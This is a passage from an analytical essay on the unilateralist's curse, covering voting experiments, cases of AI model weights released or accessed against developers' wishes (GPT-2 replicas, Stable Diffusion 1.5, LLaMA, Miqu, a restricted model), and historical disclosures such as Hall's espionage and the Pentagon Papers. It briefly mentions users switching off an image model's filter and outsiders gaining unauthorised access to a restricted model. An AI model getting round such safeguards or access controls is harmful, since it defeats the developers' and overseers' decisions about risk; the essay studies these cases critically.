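Bouton and colleagues mainly asked how a group can let any member stop a proposal and still use what its members know. They compared two such rules. Under the first, which they call unanimity, members can only approve or block. Under the second, members can approve, object or veto, and the proposal passes if nobody vetoes it and a majority approves. The second rule lets a member express doubt without stopping the proposal. Bouton and colleagues note that the United Nations Security Council intensely debated members' inability to dissent without vetoing in its early years.

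The groups had to decide whether the true state was red or blue. Each member privately saw a red or blue signal that was more likely to be right than wrong, and everyone earned a reward if the group chose correctly. They voted once, at the same time and without talking. When the two signals were equally informative, groups whose members could object without vetoing made about a third as many mistakes as groups that required unanimity, and did as well as groups that used a simple majority. Most of the improvement came from no longer rejecting good proposals.

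The theory gives a similar ratio for reviewers like those in the earlier examples. Suppose five people, each right three times in four, must decide about a release. If the release requires a unanimous vote and they vote strategically, they will block 43% of good releases and let through 14% of bad ones. If they can object without vetoing, and nobody uses the veto, both figures are about 10%.

The veto is more useful when warnings are rare but reliable. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 40% chance of spotting a harmful model's flaw and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe one. One alarm is enough to justify withholding the model, even if the other four reviewers see nothing wrong. If all five vote according to their own evidence, a simple majority will approve 68% of harmful models. If anyone who sees a flaw can veto, the group will approve only 8% of harmful models and block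 about 5% of safe ones. Bouton and colleagues tested a case of this type, with much more informative red signals, and found that both veto rules did far better than a simple majority.

Their better rule depends on people saving the veto for strong evidence. In theory, the group can also settle into a pattern where everyone who has doubts sometimes vetoes and nobody merely objects, and the rule then works no better than requiring unanimity. Bouton and colleagues suspected that the names of the options could push people towards this pattern, so they tested the same rule with different labels. Members could vote yes, vote no or abstain, where "no" was the veto and an abstention counted as an objection. The results strongly supported their suspicion that labels can change the outcome.

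A company could apply this finding to its approval forms. A form that offers only "approve" and "reject" forces a reviewer with mild doubts to choose between hiding them and stopping the release. If "no" is the ordinary way to object but counts as a veto, reviewers may stop good releases by accident. But nobody in the experiment could ignore the vote, so it provides no evidence about how a better procedure would affect an insider like Ines.

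### When talking is costly

Puca and colleagues had groups of five vote on which of two boxes a computer had chosen. Participants knew that the boxes held different mixes of red and blue balls. Each person drew one ball as evidence, and then the group could talk before voting. Discussion was free in some groups, while in others everyone paid for it. Some groups also included an expert with better information.

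One experiment compared majority voting with two kinds of unanimity in groups of five. Under veto unanimity, one vote was enough to impose the default choice. Under consensus unanimity, all five had to agree to reach either decision, and otherwise the group made none, like a hung jury. The rules for discussion matched the rules for voting. Under majority rule, a discussion began only if at least three people wanted one. Under veto unanimity, all five had to want one, and any member could end it. Under consensus unanimity, one person could start a discussion, and it continued until all five were willing to stop.

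When discussion was free, people talked most and used their information best under every voting rule. Majority and consensus performed about equally well, and veto unanimity performed slightly worse. Participants mainly shared what they had drawn, but they also coordinated how to vote. These results, like those of earlier experiments, suggest that the voting rule matters much less when people can talk freely.

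When participants had to pay for discussion, the rules produced different results. Groups under consensus unanimity talked the most and were the most likely to avoid a wrong decision. Consensus and majority both made better use of the group's information than veto unanimity did. Among groups that reached a decision, consensus also outperformed majority. Participants did not necessarily earn more under consensus, because they had to pay for the extra discussion. Puca and colleagues think majority rule may be preferable when the evidence is simple and discussion is expensive.

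Some of the advantage of consensus must come from the rules for discussion, since one person could begin it and nobody could end it alone. A company could adopt similar rules without requiring everyone to agree about the release. Any reviewer could reopen the discussion, which would then have to continue until everyone had presented their evidence.

The two kinds of unanimity could easily work the same way at an AI company. In the experiment, a group that failed to agree received a payment between the rewards for a right and a wrong decision. If reviewers fail to agree about a withheld model, it stays withheld, as it would if one of them had vetoed its release. Consensus would work differently only if the company also required agreement before closing the question. A split could then lead to something like the retrial mentioned earlier. Puca and colleagues found suggestive evidence that retrials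 could make consensus more efficient, but they want more experiments before drawing firm conclusions.

An insider who raised the idea of an unauthorised release would risk far more than a small fee. The experiments are therefore more relevant to ordinary discussion of whether the company should release the model, which mainly takes time and perhaps causes some awkwardness with managers.

### A few minutes and several years

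The games test how people reason when they know how many others can act, that everyone wants the same result, and exactly how reliable their own clue is. An insider may know none of these things. Not knowing how reliable her evidence is could make her more cautious or, if she is optimistic, lead her to assume it is excellent.

Participants in these experiments did not risk prison or their careers, and those risks would make real insiders more cautious. But an insider might also believe that a pause will lead to thousands of deaths, and nobody playing for a dollar believes that about leaving a box closed. The scenario studies are closer to the real situation because they asked professionals to consider more serious decisions, though people's answers to a scenario are only a rough guide to what they would do with a real model.

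A player in the box game gets one clue, but an insider may have access to a model for years, and will reconsider whenever a new test result or a rival's announcement appears. Each reconsideration is another opportunity to overestimate the value of a release. With five insiders and V = −2, the chance that somebody releases the model under the naive rule is 11%. If each insider formed an independent opinion four times, the chance would be 37%, the same as for 20 insiders who considered it once. The real increase would be smaller, because people's later opinions resemble their earlier ones. Insiders also have time to hear objections and repeat doubtful tests, which might make their later opinions more accurate.

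The people most likely to release a withheld model are also the hardest to study. Lewis and colleagues' eight main experiments averaged about 190 participants each, enough to measure how cautious people usually are. But in a company where 200 people can copy the weights, the outcome depends on the person most convinced that the model should be released. An experiment of this size would typically include only one or two people that extreme, too few to learn what would make them hold back.

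## AI models released against their holder's wishes

There is no public record of an employee of a leading AI company releasing a withheld frontier model on principle. The nearest cases involve students, a business partner, outside researchers and a customer's employee. Only one of these people, a student named Connor Leahy, left a detailed account of how he decided, and in the end he chose not to publish.

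### A student's copy of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it had trained in four sizes, and published only the smallest. It held back the others because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The company planned to publish the larger sizes in stages and study each one before releasing the next. Some of its staff also wanted to set an example, because they expected much more capable models within a few years and thought researchers should get used to delaying publication before it really mattered.

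Outsiders didn't have the weights of the largest GPT-2 model, but OpenAI had described its method and published some of the code. Anyone with enough skill and computing power could therefore undo the decision to withhold the model by training and releasing a similar one. By August 2019 the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*.

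Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had never worked with this type of model. He put in about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and several hundred euros of his own money. Google gave him free computing time worth around $43,000. In June he announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release his full-size copy on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

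He believed this would be good for the world. He thought OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and that making the technology public might help people cope with misinformation. He later said that OpenAI's warnings had made GPT-2 seem mysterious and a little frightening, which probably put off established researchers and made the project more attractive to him. Withholding a model may therefore change who tries to release it, by discouraging cautious people and attracting people who enjoy defying a prohibition.

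A forum post, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, collects much of what happened next. Leahy had explained his reasons in about 11,000 words, asked readers to prove him wrong, and read every reply. Many of the replies, perhaps most, favoured release. If he had treated them as a vote, he might well have gone ahead, although people who choose to write to a student about his plan to defy a company are not a random sample.

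He then talked for an hour with three people from OpenAI, including Jack Clark, its head of policy. They told him more about how propagandists might use the model, and he learned that the company had debated its decision more thoroughly than its announcement suggested. This weakened his confidence, but he still meant to publish.

Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, made a different argument. He agreed that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm. But he argued that somebody would one day build a truly dangerous model, and its developers would need to be able to take their time without rivals undercutting them or colleagues mocking them. In his view, OpenAI had made an early attempt to establish a norm of giving developers that time, and Leahy was about to break it. Leahy changed his mind immediately,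 and six days after his announcement he said that he would not release the model.

Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself, but he now counted a harm he had left out, the damage to a norm, and left the timing of release to OpenAI. This was not quite discounting as Bostrom and colleagues describe it, because he did not conclude that he had probably overestimated the benefits, or infer anything from the other groups' decisions to hold back. It is closer to complying in action while defying in thought. Shlegeris's argument may also be easier for a confident person to accept, since he never asked Leahy to concede that he was a poor judge of GPT-2. But the same argument would also have been a reason to keep a harmless and useful model private, so it is persuasive only if the norm is worth sometimes losing the benefits of such a model.

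Leahy had also greatly overestimated his copy of GPT-2, as he explained in an *Addendum*. He found this out with OpenAI's help, after he had announced his plan. On one test of predicting text, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his copy scored 109.47. He had let his training and test data mix, and had shown people samples from a half-trained version. He now doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest model, which OpenAI had published in February. An insider with the developer's own weights could not make this mistake, but she could misread a safety test just as badly.

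The weakness of the copy also makes the case harder to interpret. One commenter under the forum post pointed out that withholding a model that doesn't work is no sacrifice, and suspected that Leahy gave way because important people had treated him with respect. Another replied that a friendly hour with OpenAI had not changed Leahy's decision, and that he had answered rude critics too. Leahy thought the copy might save someone else computing time, and that releasing it would undermine what he was now saying. All of this may be true, but he never faced the harder choice of whether to withhold a model that could do what he had claimed.

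Another commenter thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately instead of giving it a public ultimatum. But Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have contacted Leahy without the public announcement, so a private letter might have left Leahy with only the arguments that had failed to persuade him. Leahy could risk announcing his plan because he had built the copy himself and had no employer to fire him. If Ines announced a similar plan, she would probably lose her access the same day.

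Leahy did not come to oppose publishing models. According to the Wikipedia article *Connor Leahy*, he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group known for its open models, and later an AI safety company, and he now campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI. He says EleutherAI published some of its work for specific reasons and delayed or withheld the rest.

### The students who went ahead

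Several other organisations held back their large models in 2019. They included Hugging Face and the university and non-profit team behind Grover, a model that wrote fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. NVIDIA trained a model five times the size of GPT-2 and published only the code. But these organisations did not all share OpenAI's fears. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news and followed OpenAI's lead out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. NVIDIA seems to have worried about bad publicity. Their restraint was therefore weaker evidence against release than five or six independent judgments would have been.

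In August 2019 two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size replication of GPT-2. They and their colleagues gave two reasons in *OpenGPT-2*. The first was that if two students with no experience of language modelling could build the model, many other people could too, so OpenAI's delay would not keep it from anyone determined. The second was that large language models were the best available way to counter the text that such models produce, so defenders needed them.

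The first reason is the futility argument, which is not by itself a reason to publish. The second, that open weights help defenders more than attackers, could justify a release. OpenAI might have had something to say about both. The students wrote to GPT-2's creators several times with technical questions and got no answer, but they did not discuss their plans with the policy team that had talked to Leahy.

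This is the clearest example of the curse's mechanism in the history of AI models. Several groups could publish, most did not, and the group most in favour decided for everyone. If six groups had judged independently under the naive rule, at least one would have published 65% of the time at V = −1 and almost every time at V = +1, so the students' decision to publish is weak evidence either way about whether publishing was a good idea.

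Once one full-size model was available, others had less reason to wait. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model, and the Grover team published its biggest version, explaining that similar models were already public. OpenAI released the original in November and said it was keeping to its plan, though a senior staff member later acknowledged that the number of similar models had contributed to the decision.

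The early release seems to have done little harm. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Solaiman and colleagues had watched public forums and found people discussing misuse, but few who seemed able to carry it out. They could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe. The students' release also added less than the size of their model suggests, because OpenAI had just published a version half as large. People surveyed by Cornell University researchers rated the credibility of the larger version's text at 6.91 out of 10 and the smaller version's at 6.72.

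Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a model of this class for about $20. Looking back that year, Clark compared the decision to withhold GPT-2 to trading in financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. If OpenAI overestimated the danger, the students corrected a mistake, but they would have published just as readily if OpenAI had been right.

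Leahy and the Brown students all relied on computing power that Google gave away. Leahy was grateful that Google had not asked for formal qualifications or a rigorous application, and the students stated that Google's help did not mean it endorsed their views. A stricter sponsor might have turned both projects away. But Gokaslan thought he could have found the computing power elsewhere, and that a patient person could have trained the model for under $10,000.

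### Partners who disagreed about Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion generates images from written descriptions. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of the university LMU Munich led its development, with support from Stability AI's team and two volunteer communities. So more than one organisation had the weights, and each could regard the model as partly its own.

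In 2022 Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI asked for its removal, calling it a leak of the company's intellectual property. In *Legal issue(s)*, julien-c, a Hugging Face employee, relayed the request and asked both sides to explain themselves in public. Runway's chief executive answered that the new version continued research already published by Runway and the university, that nobody had breached any rights, and that Stability AI had donated the computing power. Stability AI then withdrew its request.

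Stability AI did not say in that discussion why it had been withholding the model. Some commenters believed it wanted to make sexual and faked images of real people harder to produce, partly because a member of Congress had complained. Others thought the company considered the version unfinished. Runway said it wanted to let anyone create, a public-spirited aim, but it was also a young company with a product to promote.

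The dispute resembles the curse in that one partner published when the other had decided to wait. But Runway had a serious claim to be publishing its own work, and one commenter argued that the licence on earlier versions allowed anyone to distribute a modified model. The two companies may also have wanted different things, in which case they could have disagreed without either misjudging anything. The new version did not give people a wholly new ability, because version 1.4 was already public and users had quickly learned to switch off its filter. Several commenters used this to defend Runway. Withholding version 1.5 would therefore have achieved little, but nobody in the discussion had evidence about whether its improvements did more good than harm.

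One commenter argued that websites often remove a disputed file before they know who is right because an improper release usually does more damage than a needless delay. Bostrom and colleagues' argument about irreversible actions leads to the same policy, but removal works only if few people have downloaded the file.

### Thousands of people with LLaMA

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers, case by case, under a noncommercial licence. The company said it wanted to prevent misuse. It initially gave the model to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests, according to The New York Times (2023). By early March somebody had posted the weights on the anonymous forum 4chan. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first public leak of a major technology company's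 proprietary model.

Meta requested the removal of copies from other websites but defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. Whoever leaked the weights does not seem to have given a reason. The person may have believed in open science, wanted to impress people on a forum, or thought little about it, so nobody can say whether the leak was an example of the unilateralist's curse.

LLaMA had so many recipients that its leak hardly needs a special explanation. At V = −3, a single well-meaning person following the naive rule would release a model about once in 740 cases. Among 4,000 such people judging independently, the chance that at least one would release it is 99.5%. At V = −4, where release is more harmful, the chance is 12%. A group that large will also contain people who don't care about the common good. Before releasing GPT-2, OpenAI shared it with only four research organisations,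 under a legal agreement or through a controlled interface, and there is no sign that any of them leaked it. The two models also differed in other ways, and far more people wanted LLaMA.

A team at Stanford University adapted LLaMA to follow instructions and kept the weights private while it consulted Meta. The article *Runaway LLaMA* called it ironic that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules. If that is right, a leak gives the least scrupulous users an advantage, at least until the developer relents. An insider who hopes to help honest researchers should take this into account.

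Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) described how the leak intensified a wider argument about open models. Some researchers wanted open models so that outsiders could find their flaws and biases, while critics expected bad actors to exploit that openness. Meta apparently did not regard the leak as a disaster. In July 2023 it made the successor, Llama 2, freely available, with a policy that banned uses such as crime and warfare, as Confino (2023) reported. That release is only weak evidence that the leak was harmless, because Meta had commercial reasons to spread its technology and might not have been concerned about anyone the leak harmed.

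### A customer's employee and Miqu

Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unfamiliar language model on Hugging Face. It performed so well that people suspected it came from the French company Mistral, and its score on one test approached that of GPT-4, then the strongest model available. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The files were a compressed copy of an older model that Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2. Mistral had shared that model with a few customers to start working with them quickly.

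Mensch left a comment on the page suggesting that the poster might consider giving credit, but did not demand the model's removal. Mistral had never presented the model as too dangerous to publish, and it published other models itself, so the main harm to Mistral was losing some control over its own product. The employee's enthusiasm is compatible with good intentions, but the employee does not appear to have explained the decision, and there is no way to tell whether colleagues with the same access had considered publishing the model and decided against it.

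Miqu is still the closest known parallel to the case of Ines in one respect, because someone whose job gave them access to private weights released them without the developer's permission. However, that person worked for a customer, not for Mistral, which had decided to keep the model private. Each customer that receives a copy brings in employees whom the developer has not chosen and may never meet. The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify a file, which may have helped Mistral trace it.

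### Using a restricted model without releasing it

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test Mythos, a model it described as too dangerous for general release. The same day, a handful of people in a private online group gained access to it. They kept using it regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for an outside contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating.

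The group had unauthorised use of the model but did not have its weights, so this was not an unauthorised release. Nothing in the reports suggests that its members thought they were helping the world. The case matters here mainly because people outside the intended group gained access within a day of a careful, limited release. A company that counts only its own staff will underestimate how many people can undermine its decision.

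### How much the absence of a case proves

No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe an employee publishing the weights of a withheld model. OpenAI had earlier withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months. Some of its staff must have been able to publish the model during that time, but none is known to have done so.

This record is short. Companies have withheld only a modest number of the models they have trained, and have usually released those models, or something better, within months. Suppose that insiders would eventually release one withheld model in ten. There would still be a 35% chance of ten models in a row staying private, so ten models without such a release could not rule out a risk that most people would consider alarming.

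The record provides some evidence against the most pessimistic figures. The table shows how often ten harmful models would all stay private if every insider followed the naive rule and judged independently. Ten is an illustrative number, since nobody outside the companies knows the true one.

| True value of each release | 5 insiders | 50 insiders | 200 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = −1 | 0.02% | almost never | almost never |
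| V = −2 | 32% | 0.001% | almost never |
| V = −3 | 93% | 51% | 7% |

If 50 people had access to each of ten models, and releasing any of them would have been moderately harmful, insiders following the naive rule would almost certainly have released one by now. Real insiders must therefore be more restrained than the rule implies, fewer in number, or much more alike in their judgments. Fear of punishment could be enough to explain the lack of releases. If it moved 50 insiders from the V = −2 row to the V = −3 row, ten models would all stay private about half the time, but there would still be about a 49% chance of a release over the next ten models.

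Short pauses also leave people little to gain by publishing a model early. The temptation would be much greater if a company decided to keep a model internal permanently, because an insider might then think that nobody else would ever make the model's benefits available. The companies are only now debating such decisions.

Opinion among insiders may currently favour restraint as well. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a dangerously widening gap between the power of AI and people's control over it. Employees who think a model is too dangerous to release will not publish it, even if they easily could. That would explain an absence of releases by staff without showing that insiders give less weight to their own judgement. Such releases could soon occur if a company withheld a model that many of its staff considered safe.

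Some attempts may also have stayed secret. A company could quietly dismiss an employee it caught preparing to publish a model, and it would have nothing to announce if it persuaded an employee not to go ahead. The public learned about Leahy's change of mind only because he had announced his original plan.

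## Secrets that insiders in other fields disclosed on conscience

AI companies have not existed long enough to show how often conscientious insiders are wrong, but other fields have a longer record. If the unilateralist's curse is strong, many people who disclosed secrets for the common good should have misjudged the effects. Four famous cases show what kinds of mistake the disclosers made and how much evidence their colleagues' silence provided. They cannot show how often disclosers misjudge the effects, because people tend to remember disclosures that had large effects.

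### Theodore Hall and the American monopoly

Theodore Hall is the closest historical parallel to Ines, because he thought withholding a capability was itself dangerous. The Manhattan Project hired him from Harvard at 18, and in January 1944 he arrived at its Los Alamos laboratory, where he worked on implosion, the method of setting off the plutonium bomb. By that summer the German army was retreating, and Hall feared that the bomb's real target would be the Soviet Union, then an American ally, according to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*. In October he went to New York, supposedly to celebrate his birthday with his family, and found a Soviet agent. He soon began giving the Soviets details of the implosion design.

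In a written statement in the 1990s, Hall said he had worried about an American monopoly on atomic weapons if a depression followed the war (Associated Press, *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*). His wife recalled him saying that the United States might become "a very reactionary power" and dictate to everyone else (Spartacus Educational, *Theodore Hall*). The historian John Earl Haynes describes him as a young communist who went to a lot of trouble to volunteer (Nuclear Museum, *John Earl Haynes's Interview*). Both descriptions may be true. If Hall acted mainly out of loyalty to the Soviet Union, we can learn little about the curse from his case, but he does seem to have believed that two nuclear powers would be safer than one.

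Hall worked out his plan with one friend, his Harvard roommate Saville Sax, who then carried documents for him. According to Haynes, Sax was also a communist, so he was very likely to agree with Hall.

Hundreds of scientists worked at Los Alamos (Kirkus Reviews), and at least three other people there also passed secrets to the Soviet Union: Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist; David Greenglass, a machinist; and Oscar Seborer, an engineer whose role historians set out only in 2019 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project*). If 400 people knew something worth passing on, four is 1%. At that rate, the chance that at least one person acts is about 40% in a group of 50 and 87% in a group of 200. The estimate is rough, and Greenglass's own family recruited him. But these people acted in wartime, inside a guarded military laboratory, and could expect long prison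 sentences.

Hall's worry was common at Los Alamos. The physicist Martin Deutsch recalled that most people there thought the Russians should be told that the bomb existed, since they would find out anyway and secrecy would cause tension after the war. His recollection appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994), a critical history by the federation's president, Jeremy Stone. Hall later wrote that he too had at first planned only to tell a Soviet agent about the project. A vote at Los Alamos might have approved that, but there is no sign that it would have approved handing over the design.

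### Did breaking the monopoly help?

Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who wrote a book about Hall, estimate that he and Fuchs together brought the Soviet bomb forward by two to five years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so by that estimate it would otherwise have tested one between about 1951 and 1954. As with an early release of weights, the value of what they did depends on whether those years went better with two nuclear powers than they would have with one.

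The Nation credits Hall with helping to prevent an American nuclear attack. In the late 1940s the Pentagon had serious plans to strike the Soviet Union with the hundreds of bombs it expected to have by 1951, and The Nation argues that the early Soviet test thwarted those plans. It also gives Hall some credit for nobody having used a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki. That seems too generous, because the Soviet Union would have had the bomb for most of those decades even without his help.

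Hall's fear of a preventive war had some basis. In 1949 the head of the American atomic energy agency wrote in his diary that a leading congressman wanted to destroy the Soviet Union before it could strike first. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later wrote that the threat of one-sided atomic war would last until every great power had a full arsenal. But the United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not attack. Stone concludes that the West was not inclined to exploit its advantage this way, and the Los Alamos physicist Robert Serber told Stone that people with such fears "did not understand America".

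Haynes emphasises the harm. Soviet physicists already knew the theory, but they learned from espionage which of the Americans' many engineering methods had worked, so they could skip the failures and build a bomb for a fraction of the price. Stalin therefore got it while he was still in power. North Korea had been asking for years for permission to invade the South, and when Stalin finally agreed in 1950, he gave three reasons: the Soviet bomb, the communist victory in China, and an American speech that had left South Korea out of the area under direct American protection.

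The evidence about Korea is more specific than the evidence about a preventive war, because Stalin gave the bomb as a reason for the Korean War, whereas the American attack was only ever a plan. Hall's decision therefore looks more harmful than helpful from what is now known, though Stalin might have agreed to the invasion anyway. Hall was certainly wrong to expect that a nuclear stand-off would lead to a ban on the weapons, and The Nation accepts that it led to an arms race.

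Exposure of the spying also had effects that the spies probably did not consider. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the revelations influenced President Truman's decision six weeks later to pursue the hydrogen bomb at full speed. An insider estimating the value of publishing a model's weights would similarly have to predict how governments and rival companies would react to the leak.

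### Joseph Rotblat's two decisions

Joseph Rotblat was at Los Alamos in the same year as Hall and heard the same worrying claim from Groves himself. Over dinner in March 1944, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat describes feeling that this betrayed an ally whose soldiers were dying by the thousand. He did not contact Soviet intelligence. At the end of the year, once he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, he resigned and went back to Britain. The physicist Niels Bohr, who shared the fear of an arms race, had urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project. He did not succeed, and the FBI began watching him, but neither he nor Rotblat made a decision that others could not reverse.

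Bostrom and colleagues use Rotblat's earlier decision as an example. In February 1939, in Poland, he realised that splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He tried to put the idea out of his mind, as he recalled in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, but he worried that German scientists would have fewer scruples. When war broke out, he decided that Britain should work on a bomb so that it could threaten to retaliate if Hitler ever had one, though he hoped nobody would use the bomb.

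Rotblat discussed the idea of a bomb before the war, although Bostrom and colleagues write that he kept silent until it began and then set off the British bomb project by confiding in colleagues. Brown (2025) reports in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that Rotblat told his old professor in Warsaw about it in August 1939, shortly before the German invasion, and repeated the argument to James Chadwick, who ran the Liverpool laboratory where he worked. Rotblat also rightly assumed that physicists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, so somebody else would probably have raised the idea soon.

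The German physicist Werner Heisenberg later said that in the summer of 1939 twelve people could still have prevented atomic bombs by agreeing not to build them. If that is about the right number, their restraint was fragile because it depended on every one of them. With twelve people following the naive rule, the chance that someone acts is 24% at V = −2 and 87% at V = −1. Rotblat's case also differs from the simple model, because he acted out of fear that someone with a very different aim would act first.

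That fear proved unfounded. Germany had in effect decided against an atomic bomb by the summer of 1942, before Los Alamos opened, and British intelligence was convinced of this a year later. When a British adviser told Groves, Groves replied that the adviser might be right but that he did not believe it. So the scientists whose work depended on the German threat were among the last to learn that it had gone. Insiders at an AI company face a similar difficulty if they justify releasing a model by what a competitor is about to do, because the people who could best correct them may have reasons to keep quiet.

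Rotblat's original decision may still have been reasonable, since nobody in 1939 could have known how the German project would end. Forty years later he wrote that he could not promise to act differently in a similar situation. He also said that people tend to abandon their moral values once a war starts. Brown considers Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos noble but far more complicated than his own account, so it can't be read simply as a man correcting his mistake.

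### The hydrogen bomb in a magazine

In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* prepared to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The secret was a method called radiation implosion, which uses X-rays from one nuclear explosion to compress the fuel for a second. The article's author, Howard Morland, was an anti-nuclear activist with no access to classified documents. Morland (1999) explains in *The Holocaust Bomb* that he began with encyclopedia articles by two of the bomb's designers. Their drawings were roughly correct but the captions were misleading, and he worked out the rest in a few months.

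Morland and his editors thought that secrecy let a small group of officials and weapons designers make nuclear policy unchallenged. They also believed that the way to stop the bomb from spreading was to control nuclear materials, since the information would get out anyway. The government took them to court, where one official swore that the article could substantially shorten the time another country needed to build a hydrogen bomb. The judge temporarily blocked publication and said he wanted to think hard before giving the bomb to Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda. After six months the case collapsed, and the magazine published the article unchanged.

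It is hard to say how many others could have done the same. Bostrom and colleagues count four governments that knew the secret, while Morland lists five countries with hydrogen bombs in 1979. Thousands of people must have worked on those countries' weapons. But Morland was an outsider, so anyone with access to a library and enough patience could also have done it, and the government could not have kept this secret by controlling its own staff.

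The predictions of disaster seem to have been wrong. Around 2003, Morland still counted only the same five acknowledged hydrogen-bomb powers. The physicist Freeman Dyson had told him that millions would suffer, but changed his mind. In a 1984 book, Dyson suggested that the article had helped by removing the mystery that attracted brilliant scientists to weapons work. North Korea announced a hydrogen bomb test in 2017, but no public evidence links the bomb to Morland's 1979 article.

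The benefits are less certain. Morland wanted an informed public to press for disarmament, but nothing he reports shows that the article had this effect. He also admits that most people who remember the case think he published instructions for building a bomb in a garage. If the secret was as easy to work out as he argues, publishing it could have had little effect, harmful or otherwise. Editors who wrongly believed it was easy to work out would have published it just as confidently.

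### Daniel Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

In 1971 the military analyst Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. It showed how hopeless the American position was. Many people now admire him for the leak, and Bostrom and colleagues treat his case as the main difficulty for their own principle. They presume that most of his peers with access to the papers thought a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had followed the result of an imagined vote among them, he would have kept the papers secret.

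About three dozen people worked on the Pentagon Papers, and some officials read them, so perhaps 50 people could have leaked them. If the leak was clearly good (V = +1) and all 50 had followed the naive rule, about 42 would have wanted to leak. Only one did, which is roughly what the rule would produce if the leak had been quite harmful (V = −2). Anyone who thinks Ellsberg was right must therefore conclude that most of the others held back for reasons other than an honest estimate of the common good. Fear of prison and loyalty to colleagues are the obvious possibilities.

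A commenter under *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds that many of the people who kept quiet had taken part in the policies that the Pentagon Papers exposed. Ellsberg could therefore infer little from their silence about whether the public would benefit from a leak. An insider at an AI company could make a similar argument about executives whose fortunes depend on keeping a model private. But the argument is weaker for colleagues who would gain nothing from the secrecy and still think the model is dangerous.

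### The objection from history

Ellsberg's case illustrates a wider objection to the principle of conformity, which Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves. They write that it is "not at all clear" that the world would have been better off if people had followed the principle in the past. Much of what people now call progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved of them and whose institutions tried to stop them. The 2013 version of the paper included the example of Galileo, whom the principle might have required to obey the Catholic Church and stop promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, but the final version omits it.

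*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this concession. It names several people who did great good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and pressure to conform already restrain people. In Solomon Asch's experiments, for example, people went along with a group's plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines. The essay concludes that anyone who acts despite these pressures has already passed a demanding test, so a moral rule telling them to doubt themselves further would mostly stop people who were right. It adds that people invoke the curse when they want to stop somebody else from doing something, and suggests that they argue about the specific harm instead.

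This is a good argument against a general habit of deference, but some of its examples are weak evidence about the curse. Tubman defied slaveholders, and Oskar Schindler, whom the essay also praises, defied the Nazis. Their opponents' disagreement gave them no reason to doubt themselves, because it did not come from a careful estimate of the common good. The essay also lists Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. He helped prevent an irreversible act, so he is more like an insider who does not release the weights.

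Semmelweis is a better example, because his fellow doctors also wanted their patients to live. But acting alone is much safer when others can find the mistake and undo it. Semmelweis could test his idea in one hospital and count the deaths, and if he had been wrong, the doctors could have stopped washing their hands. Galileo's readers could also check his claims.

### Three replies

Bostrom and colleagues first suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, perhaps because successes have been rarer but more extreme. This explains why the record might look better than it is, but doesn't show that it is bad. If nine lone acts each do one unit of harm and a tenth does 20 units of good, the net result is 11 units of good. A principle that prevented all ten acts would be a mistake, even though nine of the ten people were wrong.

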